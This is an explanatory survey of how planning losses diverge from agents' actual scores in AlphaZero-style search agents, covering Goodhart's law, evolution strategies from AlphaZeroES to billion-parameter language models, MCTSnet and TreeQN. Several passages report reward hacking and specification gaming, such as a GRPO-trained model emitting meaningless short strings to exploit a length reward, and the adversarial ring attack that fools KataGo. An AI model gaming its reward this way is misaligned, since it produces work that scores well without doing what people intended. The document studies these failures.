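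Measuring only relevant error did not solve the problem for models learned from data. One model trained without the distractions had the lowest relevant error of any learned model, 0.011, but succeeded only 4% of the time because its predictions drifted away from anything in its training data. Another was trained on random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average errors looked small, but it didn't predict that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up, so the planner treated the goal as unreachable and never succeeded. The best learned model gave extra weight to key pickups and door openings in training. Rare but decisive positions are a problem for the model of the environment too.

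*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that learn from images. In a task that involved pushing a block into place, the first round of extra training cut prediction error by 32% and raised success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four rounds, error continued to fall but success stayed flat. Across 15 checkpoints, five from each of three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. Success from the starting positions rarest in the data began at 80% and did not rise after the first round, so the task wasn't simply too easy. However, the tests could not detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, so they may have missed a small benefit.

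Sometimes the planner's objective is at fault. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model in a two-room navigation task and found that choosing by one-step error would have selected the worst version for distant goals. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), investigated why planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. It concluded that the gap could be closed without changing the model. A better prediction loss wouldn't have helped, because the planner's objective could not use what the model already contained.

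The most direct remedy trains the model on the results of using it. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DRILL*, work with robot policies that learn from video generated by a model. Let φ be the model's parameters and θ the policy's. The policy first takes one learning step inside the model, and the model then changes so that the updated policy earns more in the target environment:

θ⁺(φ) = θ + η ∇_θ Ĵ(θ; φ)

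φ* = argmax over φ of J(θ⁺(φ))

Ĵ is the return predicted inside the model, and J is the return measured outside it. Across five simulators, Kang and colleagues' method raised the average success rate by 13.1 percentage points over WMPO, a method whose model trains on pixel error, even though the new model's pixel error was 17% higher. The method needs 30 extra simulator runs for each model update and was not tested on physical robots. A second version needs no extra runs. It weights pixel errors by how often the policy visits a state and how much better or worse than average the action was, and it works best when the effects of an action show up quickly. The full version comes close to maximising the score directly by adjusting the model's parameters.

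### Goodhart's law in a search agent

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. A loss and any estimate that a search maximises are both targets of this kind.

*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) describes a simple experiment that used the end state of a recorded transition as the goal, so the recorded action was a correct answer. An optimiser then searched for an action that the model predicted would end even closer to the goal. It found one nearby with a much lower predicted error, but carrying out that action left the system farther from the goal.

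David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the law, and search agents provide examples of each.

| Variant | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure contains noise, and choosing the highest value favours lucky errors. | The search prefers moves that the value network happens to overrate. |
| Extremal | The measure follows the goal in ordinary cases but not in unusual ones. | A search without the learned prior reaches action sequences that MuZero's model predicts badly. |
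| Causal | The measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. | One-sided games have predictable results, so adding more of them to the training data lowers the average value loss without improving play. |
| Adversarial | Someone else exploits the measure. | The ring attack leads KataGo into positions that its network wrongly rates as almost certain wins. |

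The choice of remedy depends on the variant. Averaging more independent evaluations reduces the noise behind the regressional variant, but it doesn't address the causal variant, and an adversary can still look for errors that all the evaluations share.

### The score and what people want

In an AlphaZero-style agent, the planning loss is a proxy for the score, and the score is a proxy for what people want from the agent. There can be a gap between each proxy and its target. Direct score maximisation trains on the score itself, so it can close the first gap but not the second. It may even widen the second, since a stronger optimiser is more likely to find a high-scoring behaviour that nobody intended. In language models, the corresponding problem with learned graders is called reward hacking.

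In Go, the player with more points wins, but AlphaZero-style programs usually receive the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty. Suppose a program that is ahead can choose between a safe move, which wins 99% of the time by about 1 point, and a riskier move, which wins 97% of the time by about 20 points. It plays the safe move and gives up about 19 points. This is correct if only the win counts, but Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) note in *Leela Zero Score* that it is a drawback for someone who wants to learn the best move or play with a handicap. With a large handicap, every move may have almost the same low win probability, so win probability is little help in finding the best one.

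KataGo and SAI, another program in the AlphaGo Zero line, account for the margin differently. KataGo learns to predict the final margin as an additional target, and its search maximises a weighted sum of the win probability and the expected value of a nonlinear function of the margin. If the weighted margin term added 0.01 to the safe move's win probability of 0.99, and 0.10 to the 0.97 of the move with the larger margin, the totals would be 1.00 and 1.07, and KataGo would play the move with the larger margin.

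SAI trains only on wins and losses, so it has to infer the margin. Its network produces an S-shaped curve that shows how the win probability would change if a player received extra points. One of the curve's two parameters, α, can be read as the expected margin, and the other, β, sets its steepness. A program with such a curve can look for moves that would still win after a deduction of several points. KataGo's method uses more information from each game than SAI's, but its designer has to decide how much weight to give points relative to wins.

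Pasqualini and colleagues tested the simplest alternative, training on the margin alone. Their program, Leela Zero Score, played 1.4 million training games on a 9×9 board before it stopped improving. A strong amateur then beat it 14–1. The program won 48% of its games against a version of SAI rated about 3,000 Elo and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. In balanced positions it often lost because it played for a larger lead when a narrow win was available.

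Maximising the average margin can lead an agent to play this way. A certain win by 1 point is worth 1. A gamble that wins by 30 points half the time and loses by 20 the other half is worth 5 on average, so the agent chooses the gamble. This is a serious fault if the goal is to win, although the agent is doing what its score rewards. The experiment was a single training run on a small board, and weak play may explain many of the losses, so the result doesn't rule out margin training in general. It does support the cautious design of KataGo and SAI, in which winning remains the main objective.

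### Whether AlphaZero "optimises reward"

The habit of giving away points also came up in an online forum dispute over whether AlphaZero "optimises reward". One side argues that training a network on rewards and then searching with its estimates does not make the whole system pursue reward. The system may instead pursue something that correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. It would count as optimising reward if most of its strength came from searching over actual rewards, but in AlphaZero much of it comes from the network.

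The opposing view is that the network only reduces the amount of search needed. With enough simulations, the tree would cover the whole game, real results would replace the network's estimates, and any mistaken preference for captures would disappear. On this view, the fact that programs sacrifice points to make a win safer shows that they maximise the chance of winning rather than a rough proxy for it.

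The argument from unlimited search is correct when the agent knows the rules, but real searches are far from that limit. With 800 simulations in the middle of a Go game, nearly all the evaluations come from the network. KataGo remained vulnerable to the ring attack even with far larger searches. MuZero searches in a learned model, which may be wrong, so more search leads at best to the optimal plan in that model. The sacrifices of points are still good evidence that the network has learned to do more than count territory, at least in familiar positions. Part of the disagreement is about the word "optimise". Training does adjust the network towards actual results, but in play the agent maximises its current estimate of them, which can be far off, as it was in the games KataGo lost to the ring attack.

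## Maximising the agent's score directly with evolution strategies

AlphaZeroES trains an AlphaZero-style agent without the planning loss. Martin and Sandholm keep the network and search unchanged, let the whole agent play complete episodes, and move the network's parameters in the direction that raises the score. On all five single-agent tasks they tried, this gave higher scores than ordinary AlphaZero training. This is an unusually direct test of whether the planning loss limits an agent's score, but the experiment changed both the objective and the optimiser, so it doesn't show which made the difference.

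Both agents use the Gumbel MuZero search of Danihelka and colleagues, but with the real rules of each task instead of a learned model, so model errors don't affect the comparison.

### One update, step by step

Evolution strategies (ES) try random changes to a set of parameters and move towards the changes that score best. The idea dates back at least to the 1970s and became prominent again with OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), which reported results on Atari games and simulated robots that rivalled standard reinforcement learning. AlphaZeroES uses OpenAI's version, which treats the agent as a black box. It needs only the score that each set of parameters produces, so it works even though the agent's search has no useful derivative.

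One update works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector z with one entry per parameter, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Play an episode with the parameters θ + σz and another with θ − σz, using the full search at every move. The constant σ sets the size of the change.
3. Subtract the second score from the first to get the difference δ.
4. Do this for n random vectors and compute g = Σ δz / (2σn).
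5. Give g to an ordinary optimiser, which moves θ in that direction.

Suppose the network has a single parameter, σ is 0.1, and two draws give z = 1 and z = −0.5. The score differences are 0.04 and −0.02. Then

g = (0.04 × 1 + (−0.02) × (−0.5)) / (2 × 0.1 × 2) = 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125

Since g is positive, the optimiser raises the parameter. Both draws give a slope of 0.2. In the first, the parameter differed by 0.2 between the two runs and the score by 0.04. In the second, the differences were −0.1 and −0.02. The estimate g is lower than 0.2 because it weights each slope by z², which averages only 0.625 over these two draws. Over many draws, the average of z² approaches 1 and g approaches 0.2.

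The method works despite the search's sudden jumps because it doesn't climb the score of θ itself. It climbs the average score of a cloud of agents around θ. The gradient of this average is

∇ E[f(θ + σz)] = E[f(θ + σz) z] / σ

where f is the score of one episode. For example, suppose an agent scores 1 if a certain weight is above 0 and otherwise scores 0, because the search takes a different branch at that point. If the weight is −0.05, the derivative is zero and gives no hint that a small increase would help. With σ = 0.1, however, 31% of the perturbed agents have a weight above 0. Each increase of 0.01 in the central weight adds about 3.5 percentage points to that share, so the average score has a clear upward slope.

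Averaging also tends to lead ES to settings that score well along with their neighbours, because a setting that scores very well but fails after a slight change has a low average.

### How much a score can tell

The price of treating the agent as a black box is noise. Suppose the score is roughly linear over the range of the perturbations. Let G be its true gradient, d the number of parameters, and s² the variance that luck adds to one episode's score. The total variance of g is then

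[(d + 1)|G|² + d s² / (2σ²)] / n

Both terms grow with the number of parameters. The first remains even without luck, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the true gradient, so a good estimate requires averaging over many directions. The table shows how closely g typically aligns with G when there is no luck, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

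| Parameters | 500 pairs of episodes | 5,000 pairs of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 740 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 1 million | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The first row is close to the conditions of the AlphaZeroES experiment. The layer formula in the 2024 paper gives about 740 parameters for the travelling salesman network and fewer than 1,000 for the networks used in the other tasks. The two versions of the paper used batches of 10,000 and 1,000 episodes, which make 5,000 and 500 pairs if each run is a single episode.

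Luck adds to this, because the travelling salesman agent gets a new random map in every episode and some maps have much shorter tours than others. Suppose a perturbation shortens the average tour by 0.02, while luck gives single scores a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two runs of a pair use different maps, it takes about 450 pairs to reduce the standard error of the average difference to 0.02. Using the same map for both runs cancels much of the luck. ES doesn't need a precise estimate of each perturbation's effect, but the sum it computes contains the same noise.

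ES gets one number from each episode, while AlphaZero gets targets for every position, of which there are 20 in a travelling salesman tour and 50 in Sokoban. The ES score is noisy, but it measures what the designer wants, so the noise averages out with enough episodes. In AlphaZero, an error that the search makes every time stays in the targets however many episodes it plays.

ES is also easy to run on many machines in parallel. All workers start from the same random seed, so each can reconstruct every other worker's perturbation. They need to exchange only the score differences, one number per pair, and then each computes the same g. Workers that train by backpropagation have to share gradients with one number per parameter, so ES greatly reduces communication for models with billions of parameters, though the saving is negligible with 740.

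### Five single-agent tasks

Martin and Sandholm chose tasks in which the state is naturally a set of objects, such as cities or boxes. They used a DeepSets network, which gives equivalent outputs whatever order the objects come in. It has two hidden layers of 16 units. The search runs 8 simulations per move, and σ is 0.1. Each experiment had 10 trials of 4 hours.

AlphaZeroES reached the higher score in every task. Martin and Sandholm also tracked both parts of the planning loss, although AlphaZeroES never uses them:

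| Task | Score | Policy loss under AlphaZeroES | Value loss under AlphaZeroES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: reach 20 targets on a 10×10 grid in 50 steps | targets reached | no noticeable fall | no noticeable fall |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto goal squares in 50 steps | goals covered | no noticeable fall | no noticeable fall |
| Travelling salesman: visit 20 cities | minus the tour length | fell about as much as AlphaZero's | fell, but less than AlphaZero's |
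| Vertex k-center: place facilities at 20 of 40 points | minus the largest distance from any point to a facility | hardly fell | hardly fell |
| Maximum diversity: choose 20 of 40 points | smallest distance between two chosen points | fell about as much as AlphaZero's | no noticeable fall |

In the travelling salesman task, the value loss did not fall at the highest learning rate.

Several features make the comparison fair. Martin and Sandholm tested both methods over a wide range of learning rates, since the two objectives may need different step sizes. In the 2025 version, they also compare the agents after equal numbers of training episodes, so AlphaZeroES didn't win by playing more. The agents had to solve new random problems each time instead of memorising one. Sokoban levels came from a collection of 900,000 and were randomly rotated and reflected.

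The 2025 version calls the improvement "dramatic" and says that AlphaZeroES learns significantly faster. Both versions show the scores as learning curves, without a table of final values. They don't compare the agents with specialised solvers, since the aim was to compare two ways of training a general agent. The experiments therefore rank the two training methods but don't show how close either came to the best possible play.

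### Why the score can rise while the losses stay high

Martin and Sandholm suggest that the planning loss measures self-consistency, or how closely the network's predictions match the results of the agent's own search and play. Strong play may not require this match and may be easier to learn. This fits the earlier point that a network can match its own search perfectly while both rank the wrong move highest.

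For example, AlphaZero trains the value output to predict the result, while AlphaZeroES trains it as a number for the search to use and pushes it towards the real result only if this improves play. The value loss can therefore stay high without harming play. As in the earlier two-move example, an error that is the same everywhere cancels when the search compares moves, unless the search reaches the end of the episode and includes actual results in the comparison.

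ES can also adjust the scale of the value outputs to suit the search, whereas AlphaZero's value loss pushes it towards the scale of the real results. Doubling all the value outputs gives them more influence relative to the prior, and the best balance depends on how reliable the estimates are after only 8 simulations. Martin and Sandholm didn't test whether their agents learned to adjust the scale in this way.

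A fall in the policy loss is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the network has learned to anticipate the search or that the search has lost its influence over the network's first choice. The second can happen because the Gumbel training target starts from the network's own logits and adjusts them for the values the search found. If ES makes the network very confident, the logits outweigh the adjustment, the target becomes almost identical to the network's output, and the cross-entropy approaches zero. Measuring how often the search changes the network's preferred move would distinguish the two cases.

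In navigation, Sokoban and vertex k-center, an agent overtook AlphaZero without a noticeable fall in its policy or value loss, so a low planning loss is not necessary for a better score. In the travelling salesman and maximum diversity tasks, AlphaZero scored lower, although its policy loss fell about as much as the other agent's and its value loss fell more. However, each agent's loss compares its network with its own search and results, so equal losses are measured against different targets. The results also do not show that reducing the loss lowered AlphaZero's score, since AlphaZero might have scored even worse without the reduction.

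### A better objective or a better optimiser

AlphaZero follows the gradient of the planning loss, while AlphaZeroES follows a noisy estimate of the gradient of a smoothed score. The two methods also explore differently. ES tries out whole strategies by changing the parameters and keeping them fixed for an episode, and its random steps may help it escape from poor solutions. Ordinary gradient descent might have stopped at a worse solution even with an ideal objective.

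Some of the shared settings may also have suited one method better than the other. ES benefits from a batch of 10,000 episodes because it needs many pairs to average out the noise. In the travelling salesman task, the same batch gives AlphaZero 200,000 positions. A much smaller batch would probably give a good gradient, so AlphaZero could have taken more steps with the same number of episodes.

Another concern is that the planning loss adds the value and policy losses without weights, although the tasks have very different score scales. A random tour of 20 cities has an average length of about 10.4, so a network that starts by predicting zero has a squared error of more than 100 per position, while the policy loss of a uniform guess is at most 3.0. In maximum diversity, 20 points in a unit square can't all be more than about 0.3 apart, so the same network's squared error is below 0.1, while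 the policy loss is up to 3.7. The value loss therefore dominates at the start in the tour task but contributes little in maximum diversity. Both losses affect the network's first layer, which has only 16 units. A sweep over learning rates doesn't correct the balance, because it scales both losses together.

Further experiments could separate these explanations:

| Experiment | Result that would implicate the planning loss |
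|---|---|
| Use ES to minimise the planning loss | The score stays low although the optimiser is the same |
| Continue training a finished AlphaZero network with ES on the score | The score rises while the planning loss stays level or rises |
| Continue training a finished AlphaZeroES network on the planning loss | The loss falls and the score falls with it |
| Give AlphaZero smaller batches and tuned weights for the two losses | AlphaZeroES keeps its lead |

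In the first experiment, the targets must come from the unperturbed agent. Otherwise ES could reduce the loss by changing the search's output to match the network's, even if that makes the search's output worse. Backpropagation can't do this because it treats the targets as constants. The third experiment would be especially informative because it starts from a network known to play well and tests whether the standard loss makes it play worse.

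Another control would train the same small network with ES but without search. If it scored as well as AlphaZeroES, the gain would come from learning a good standalone policy, and the claim that the agent has learned to use its search would lose its support. A second comparison would train the network without search using policy gradients, which also maximise the score but with a different optimiser. As of December 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication, and nobody seems to have run these controls.

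### Larger networks, larger searches and opponents

The network has fewer than 1,000 parameters, so ES can estimate the gradient well from a few thousand episodes. Its sixteen units may also be too few to both predict results accurately and choose good moves. The planning loss requires the network to do both, while ES can use all its capacity for whatever raises the score. If this limited capacity explains the gain, the gap should narrow as the network grows, even if ES remains just as good an optimiser.

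The search budget could have a similar effect. Eight simulations cover a small part of the choices when there are 20 cities or 40 points. The Gumbel method was designed for budgets this small, so the AlphaZero baseline is reasonable, but a larger search would give the network better moves to copy. Every ES evaluation also has to run the search. With 800 simulations per move, a game of 200 moves needs about 160,000 network evaluations. An AlphaZero training game needs just as many, but AlphaZero learns from every position in it.

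Martin and Sandholm limited their question to single-agent tasks. In a two-player game, the average score in self-play is always zero. ES could avoid this by playing the agent with θ + σz against the one with θ − σz and using the result as δ. But the signal would be very weak. If the two differ by 10 Elo, the stronger one would win 51.4% of games if there were no draws, an average result of about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. A single game's result has a standard deviation of about 1, so it takes around 1,200 games for the standard error to be as small as that average. Beating a similar agent also doesn't guarantee progress against other opponents, as the ring attack on KataGo showed.

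Direct score maximisation may still work in games. How well it works depends on whether the noise grows as fast as the parameter count suggests, and the best recent evidence on that comes from language models.

### Evolution strategies with billions of parameters

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES with a population of 30 to train all the parameters of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. By the formula for the variance of g, this should not work. With 1.5 billion parameters and 30 perturbations per update, the estimated gradient is almost exactly at right angles to the true one, with an alignment of about 0.00014.

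The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Each perturbed model answers the training questions and gets a score. The method subtracts the population's average score from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and weights each perturbation by the result. The models always output their most probable next word, so every difference in score comes from the parameters. To save memory, the program perturbs one layer at a time and stores only the random seeds.

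Qiu and colleagues compared ES with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. With equal numbers of evaluations, ES did best on all seven models. ES raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen model, which has 7 billion parameters, from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the other methods raised it to at most 55.1%.

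A second group got a different ranking. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES program with another implementation of GRPO. GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight combinations of model and task. Two models appear in both studies, with these results on Countdown:

| Model | Study | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
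| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For the Llama model, the ES results nearly agree, while the GRPO result more than doubled. Abdi and colleagues mention implementation, settings and evaluation as possible reasons for the difference. Their comparison is a reason for caution about AlphaZeroES, which relies on one group's implementation of the AlphaZero baseline. It also confirms the more surprising part of the original result, since ES needed only 30 perturbations to bring the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model close to the performance of a strong gradient method.

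*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison with matched amounts of computation, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. The first column shows how often a single answer was correct, and the second how often at least one of 32 answers was correct, averaged over four mathematics tests.

| Training | One answer | At least one of 32 |
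|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 77.4% |
| GRPO | 52.9% | 78.0% |
| ES | 49.9% | 78.9% |

Both methods were optimising the chance that a single answer is correct, and GRPO raised it more. ES kept the answers more varied. In an easier setting, ES lowered the average single-answer accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 60.1% to 59.6%. So ES can work at this scale, but these results don't suggest that it is the better optimiser for a given objective.

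### Why so few perturbations can be enough

The variance formula counts every direction in parameter space, but many directions barely affect the score. If an update of size α goes in the direction g, the score changes by roughly

α G·g + (α²/2) g·Hg

where H describes how the score curves in each direction. Noise in a direction with no slope and no curvature moves the parameters without changing the score. The cost of noise therefore depends on the number of directions in which the score curves noticeably, which may be far smaller than the number of parameters. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this is why their small population works, although they didn't test it.

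Ba and colleagues found evidence that fits this explanation. Their ES models ended up 41 to 44 times as far from their starting parameters as their GRPO models did. But accuracy on the trained task stayed roughly the same when they reset the smallest changes, which made up 78% to 93% of all changed parameters at one threshold. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) likewise describes ES and GRPO as reaching similar accuracy through different weight changes.

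Larger models seemed to need fewer perturbations. After 300 updates on school mathematics problems, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's reward was 0.035 lower with 16 perturbations than with 64. The gap was 0.005 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The gap may have shrunk partly because the largest model already had a reward of about 0.90, which left less room to improve.

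Weight changes that don't affect the trained task can still damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues used ES to train a model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Countdown performance levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. GRPO didn't cause this decline. Ba and colleagues found that other abilities mostly survived, and they attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a training set of only 200 examples. A search agent trained with ES on a narrow set of starting positions could likewise get worse at positions outside that set.

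### Cheaper perturbations

Even if the noise is manageable, trying thousands of versions of a large model is expensive, because each needs its own set of weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduce this cost with a method called EGGROLL. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, it builds each perturbation from two thin matrices:

E = AB^T / √r

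A has m rows, B has n rows, and both have r columns. With r = 1, perturbing a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The computer can also do the main multiplication once for all versions of the model and add a small correction for each. In billion-parameter models, this made training about a hundred times faster. Each perturbation is very restricted, but the update sums many of them, so it can change the matrix in every direction.

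The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that if the score is roughly linear, rank-one perturbations at a width of 4,096 add only 0.098% to the sampling variance of ordinary ES. Sarkar and colleagues tested EGGROLL on 16 reinforcement learning tasks, with networks trained from scratch, and found that it matched ordinary ES on seven, beat it on seven and did worse on two. They also trained a language model with 14 billion parameters for 12 hours on 32 GPUs, which raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%.

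Another of their experiments shows how much more compute ES can need when good targets are available. Language models normally learn by predicting each next character or word of a text, so every position has a target, much as in AlphaZero. Sarkar and colleagues instead used ES to train a small language model from scratch. With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by backpropagation. But the ES run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the two models had different designs. A population of 2 did much worse, so the small populations that work for fine-tuning are evidently not enough for training from scratch.

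AlphaZeroES might also save computation by dropping its mirrored pairs. Subtracting the scores of two runs reduces noise only if chance affects both runs in much the same way. Ba and colleagues found that pairs gave no advantage in mathematical reasoning, because a small change in an early word leads to a completely different answer. The same could happen in a search agent when a perturbation changes an early move. Kaya and Hashemi replace each pair with a single run and compare its score with the average score of the other runs. With equal training time, this method did significantly better than pairs in 11 of 14 language-model experiments and significantly worse in none.

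### What carries over to a search agent

The results for language models weaken the objection that ES can't handle large networks, but most of them start from a pretrained model, whereas AlphaZeroES starts from random parameters. A closer parallel would be to train a large network on the planning loss and then use ES to raise the complete agent's score. The network would already play well, so small changes might be enough to adapt its priors and values to the search. This experiment is also one of the controls that would show whether training on the planning loss alone yields a lower score than the network could reach.

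A larger search agent may need smaller perturbations, because a random change with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters has a total length of about σ√d. At σ = 0.1, that is 2.7 for 740 parameters and 100 for a million. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as d grows. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit even for some smooth functions.

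ES can handle the jumps that tree search creates because its perturbations are large enough to cross them. If the perturbation size σ is tiny, most pairs of agents may play the same moves on a given map and return a difference of zero. Averaging over many maps helps, since a small change will alter a decision on at least a few of them. Qiu and colleagues' results with language models are encouraging because those models also choose their words by picking a maximum, which creates similar jumps. It is unknown whether the signal remains strong enough after a search with hundreds of simulations.

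A stronger optimiser can also make flaws in the score more harmful. Qiu and colleagues tested this by rewarding a model only for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct ones. GRPO sometimes trained the model to produce short strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a penalty for moving away from the original model. ES didn't do this in their runs, even without a penalty. They argue that a trick that depends on exact parameter values has a low average score over the cloud of perturbed models that ES samples. This would not prevent a trick that works throughout the cloud, such as gambling for a large margin in Go when the score is the average margin.

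## Training the search itself, by gradients and by match results

AlphaZeroES trains the network on the score, but leaves the rules for directing simulations and combining their results as their designers wrote them. Some researchers have built the search out of neural networks so that gradients can train these rules too. Others train the network on the usual losses and adjust a few search settings according to game results. Work from 2026 uses game results to select whole search programs written by language models, and to learn how long an agent should search.

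### MCTSnet: a search made of neural networks

Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, replace most of the rules of MCTS with small networks. An ordinary MCTS node stores visit counts and average values. A node in MCTSnet stores a vector of 128 numbers, and training determines what they represent. A simulation has three steps, and a final step follows the last simulation:

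1. Starting at the root, a simulation policy turns each node's vector into move probabilities and draws a move from them. The real rules of the game give the next position.
2. When the simulation reaches a new position, an embedding network produces that node's first vector.
3. On the way back to the root, a backup network updates each parent's vector h to h + g·f. It computes g and f from the parent's vector, the child's vector, the reward and the move. Since g lies between 0 and 1, the network can ignore an unhelpful simulation by setting g close to 0.
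4. After the last simulation, a readout network turns the root's vector into move probabilities for the real decision.

The training loss is −log p(a*), where p(a*) is the probability that the readout network gives to the correct move a*. Guez and colleagues took the correct moves from an ordinary MCTS that used about 2,000 simulations per move. It played 250,000 levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and solved about 92% of them. MCTSnet therefore learns to imitate a stronger search. AlphaZero's policy loss applies to the network's probabilities before the search, while this loss applies to the decision after it, so it trains the search for the choice the agent makes. But the loss still differs from the score, because it treats a move that solves the level by a different route as an error, and it penalizes a harmless deviation as much as one that traps a box for good.

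The final probabilities change smoothly with the vectors, so ordinary backpropagation can train the embedding, backup and readout networks. The simulation policy needs a separate estimator because it makes discrete choices between branches. Guez and colleagues use REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more likely if a good outcome follows it. Plain REINFORCE credits every choice in the search with the same final loss, which makes the signal very noisy. They therefore compute the loss after every simulation and credit each simulation with the improvements from that point on. A discount γ sets the weight of later improvements.

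Suppose the correct move has a probability of 0.40 after simulation 10, 0.50 after simulation 11, 0.45 after simulation 12 and 0.80 at the end. With γ = 0, simulation 11 gets a credit of 0.22 and simulation 12 a penalty of 0.11. With γ = 1, the later rise to 0.80 also counts, so simulation 11 gets a credit of 0.69 and simulation 12 a credit of 0.47. Only γ = 1 follows the true loss, but lower values trained a better search because they reduced the noise.

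| Agent | Simulations per move | Sokoban levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS with a value network | 25 | about 30% |
| MCTS with policy and value networks | 25 | about 65% |
| MCTSnet | 25 | 84% |

MCTS with only a value network needed about 20 times as many simulations to match MCTSnet. To test whether MCTSnet looks ahead, Guez and colleagues trained a copy with a fake simulator in which no move changes the position. The copy had the same networks and the same amount of computation but solved fewer levels. Even a version that chose its simulations at random did reasonably well, so much of the benefit seems to come from the vectors and the learned backup. An earlier agent that learned from rewards solved 87% of levels, but it trained on ten times as many steps, so the two results don't show whether learning from rewards or from imitation works better.

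### TreeQN and ATreeC: fixed trees

*TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) avoids discrete choices inside the search by trying every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth, so backpropagation can train the whole tree without a separate estimator. But with 18 actions, a tree of depth 2 has 324 end states and one of depth 3 has 5,832, so the experiments stop at depth 3.

The tree grows inside a learned model, which predicts rewards and hidden states. To pass values back up, it uses a soft maximum,

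b(x) = Σ_i x_i · softmax(x)_i

For two branches worth 1 and 0, the soft maximum gives 0.73 instead of 1. It sends gradients along every branch, whereas an ordinary maximum would train only the best one.

TreeQN's main loss is the squared error between the predicted value of an action and a target made of up to five steps of real rewards plus an estimate of the rewards after them. This is a form of value loss, so it can diverge from the score in the same ways as other value losses. ATreeC instead converts the tree's values into move probabilities and trains them with a policy gradient on the rewards, so it comes closest of the three designs to training a search on the score.

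| Design | Tree | Model | Main training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTSnet | grows where the learned policy leads | real rules | moves of a larger search |
| TreeQN | every sequence up to a fixed depth | learned | predicted action values |
| ATreeC | every sequence up to a fixed depth | learned | policy gradient on rewards |

Farquhar and colleagues also tried two auxiliary losses on the Atari game Seaquest. A loss on predicted rewards helped when its weight was moderate, but a loss on predicted hidden states gave no benefit. They suggest this is because predicted rewards are part of the value target, while accurate hidden states may not serve the main objective, which would be another case of objective mismatch.

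With the reward loss, TreeQN beat a comparable network without a tree in eight of nine Atari games. In Seaquest, the depth-1 version scored 9,302, compared with 3,465 for the network without a tree. Depth-2 trees were not clearly better than depth-1 trees, so separating the reward from the value of the next state probably helped more than looking further ahead. The agents often left the branch rated highest in their tree, so training had made the tree useful for choosing the next action but not reliable as a plan.

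### Tuning AlphaGo by win rate

A designer can also keep the search algorithm fixed and use game results to tune its few adjustable settings. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind tuned between 3 and 10 settings at a time. These included the exploration constants, the temperatures of the network's outputs and the weight of the value network relative to fast random playouts, which early versions of AlphaGo also used to evaluate positions.

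The team had first tried one setting at a time, with 1,000 games for each value. Six settings with five values each would have taken 8.3 days on 400 GPUs. Bayesian optimisation needs fewer games because it fits a statistical model of the win rate to all the results so far. The model predicts the win rate for every combination of settings, along with its uncertainty. The next combination to try is the one with the highest expected improvement,

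EI(θ) = E[max(f(θ) − f*, 0)]

where f(θ) is the win rate with settings θ and f* is the best win rate so far. Suppose f* is 60%. A combination with a predicted win rate of 60%, give or take 2 points, has an expected improvement of 0.8 points. One with a prediction of 58%, give or take 8 points, has an expected improvement of 2.3 points, so the method tries it first even though its predicted win rate is lower.

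Each trial was only 50 games against a fixed version of AlphaGo, so the measured win rate had a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The statistical model makes up for this by combining evidence from similar settings. The method recommends the settings with the highest predicted win rate rather than the highest observed one, which may be due to luck.

| What the team tuned | Result |
|---|---|
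| Search settings, two versions before the Lee Sedol match | 63.2% and 64.4% of games won |
| Thinking time for each move | 66.5% of games won against a fixed 30 seconds |
| Fast players that generated training games | 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo gained in four versions |

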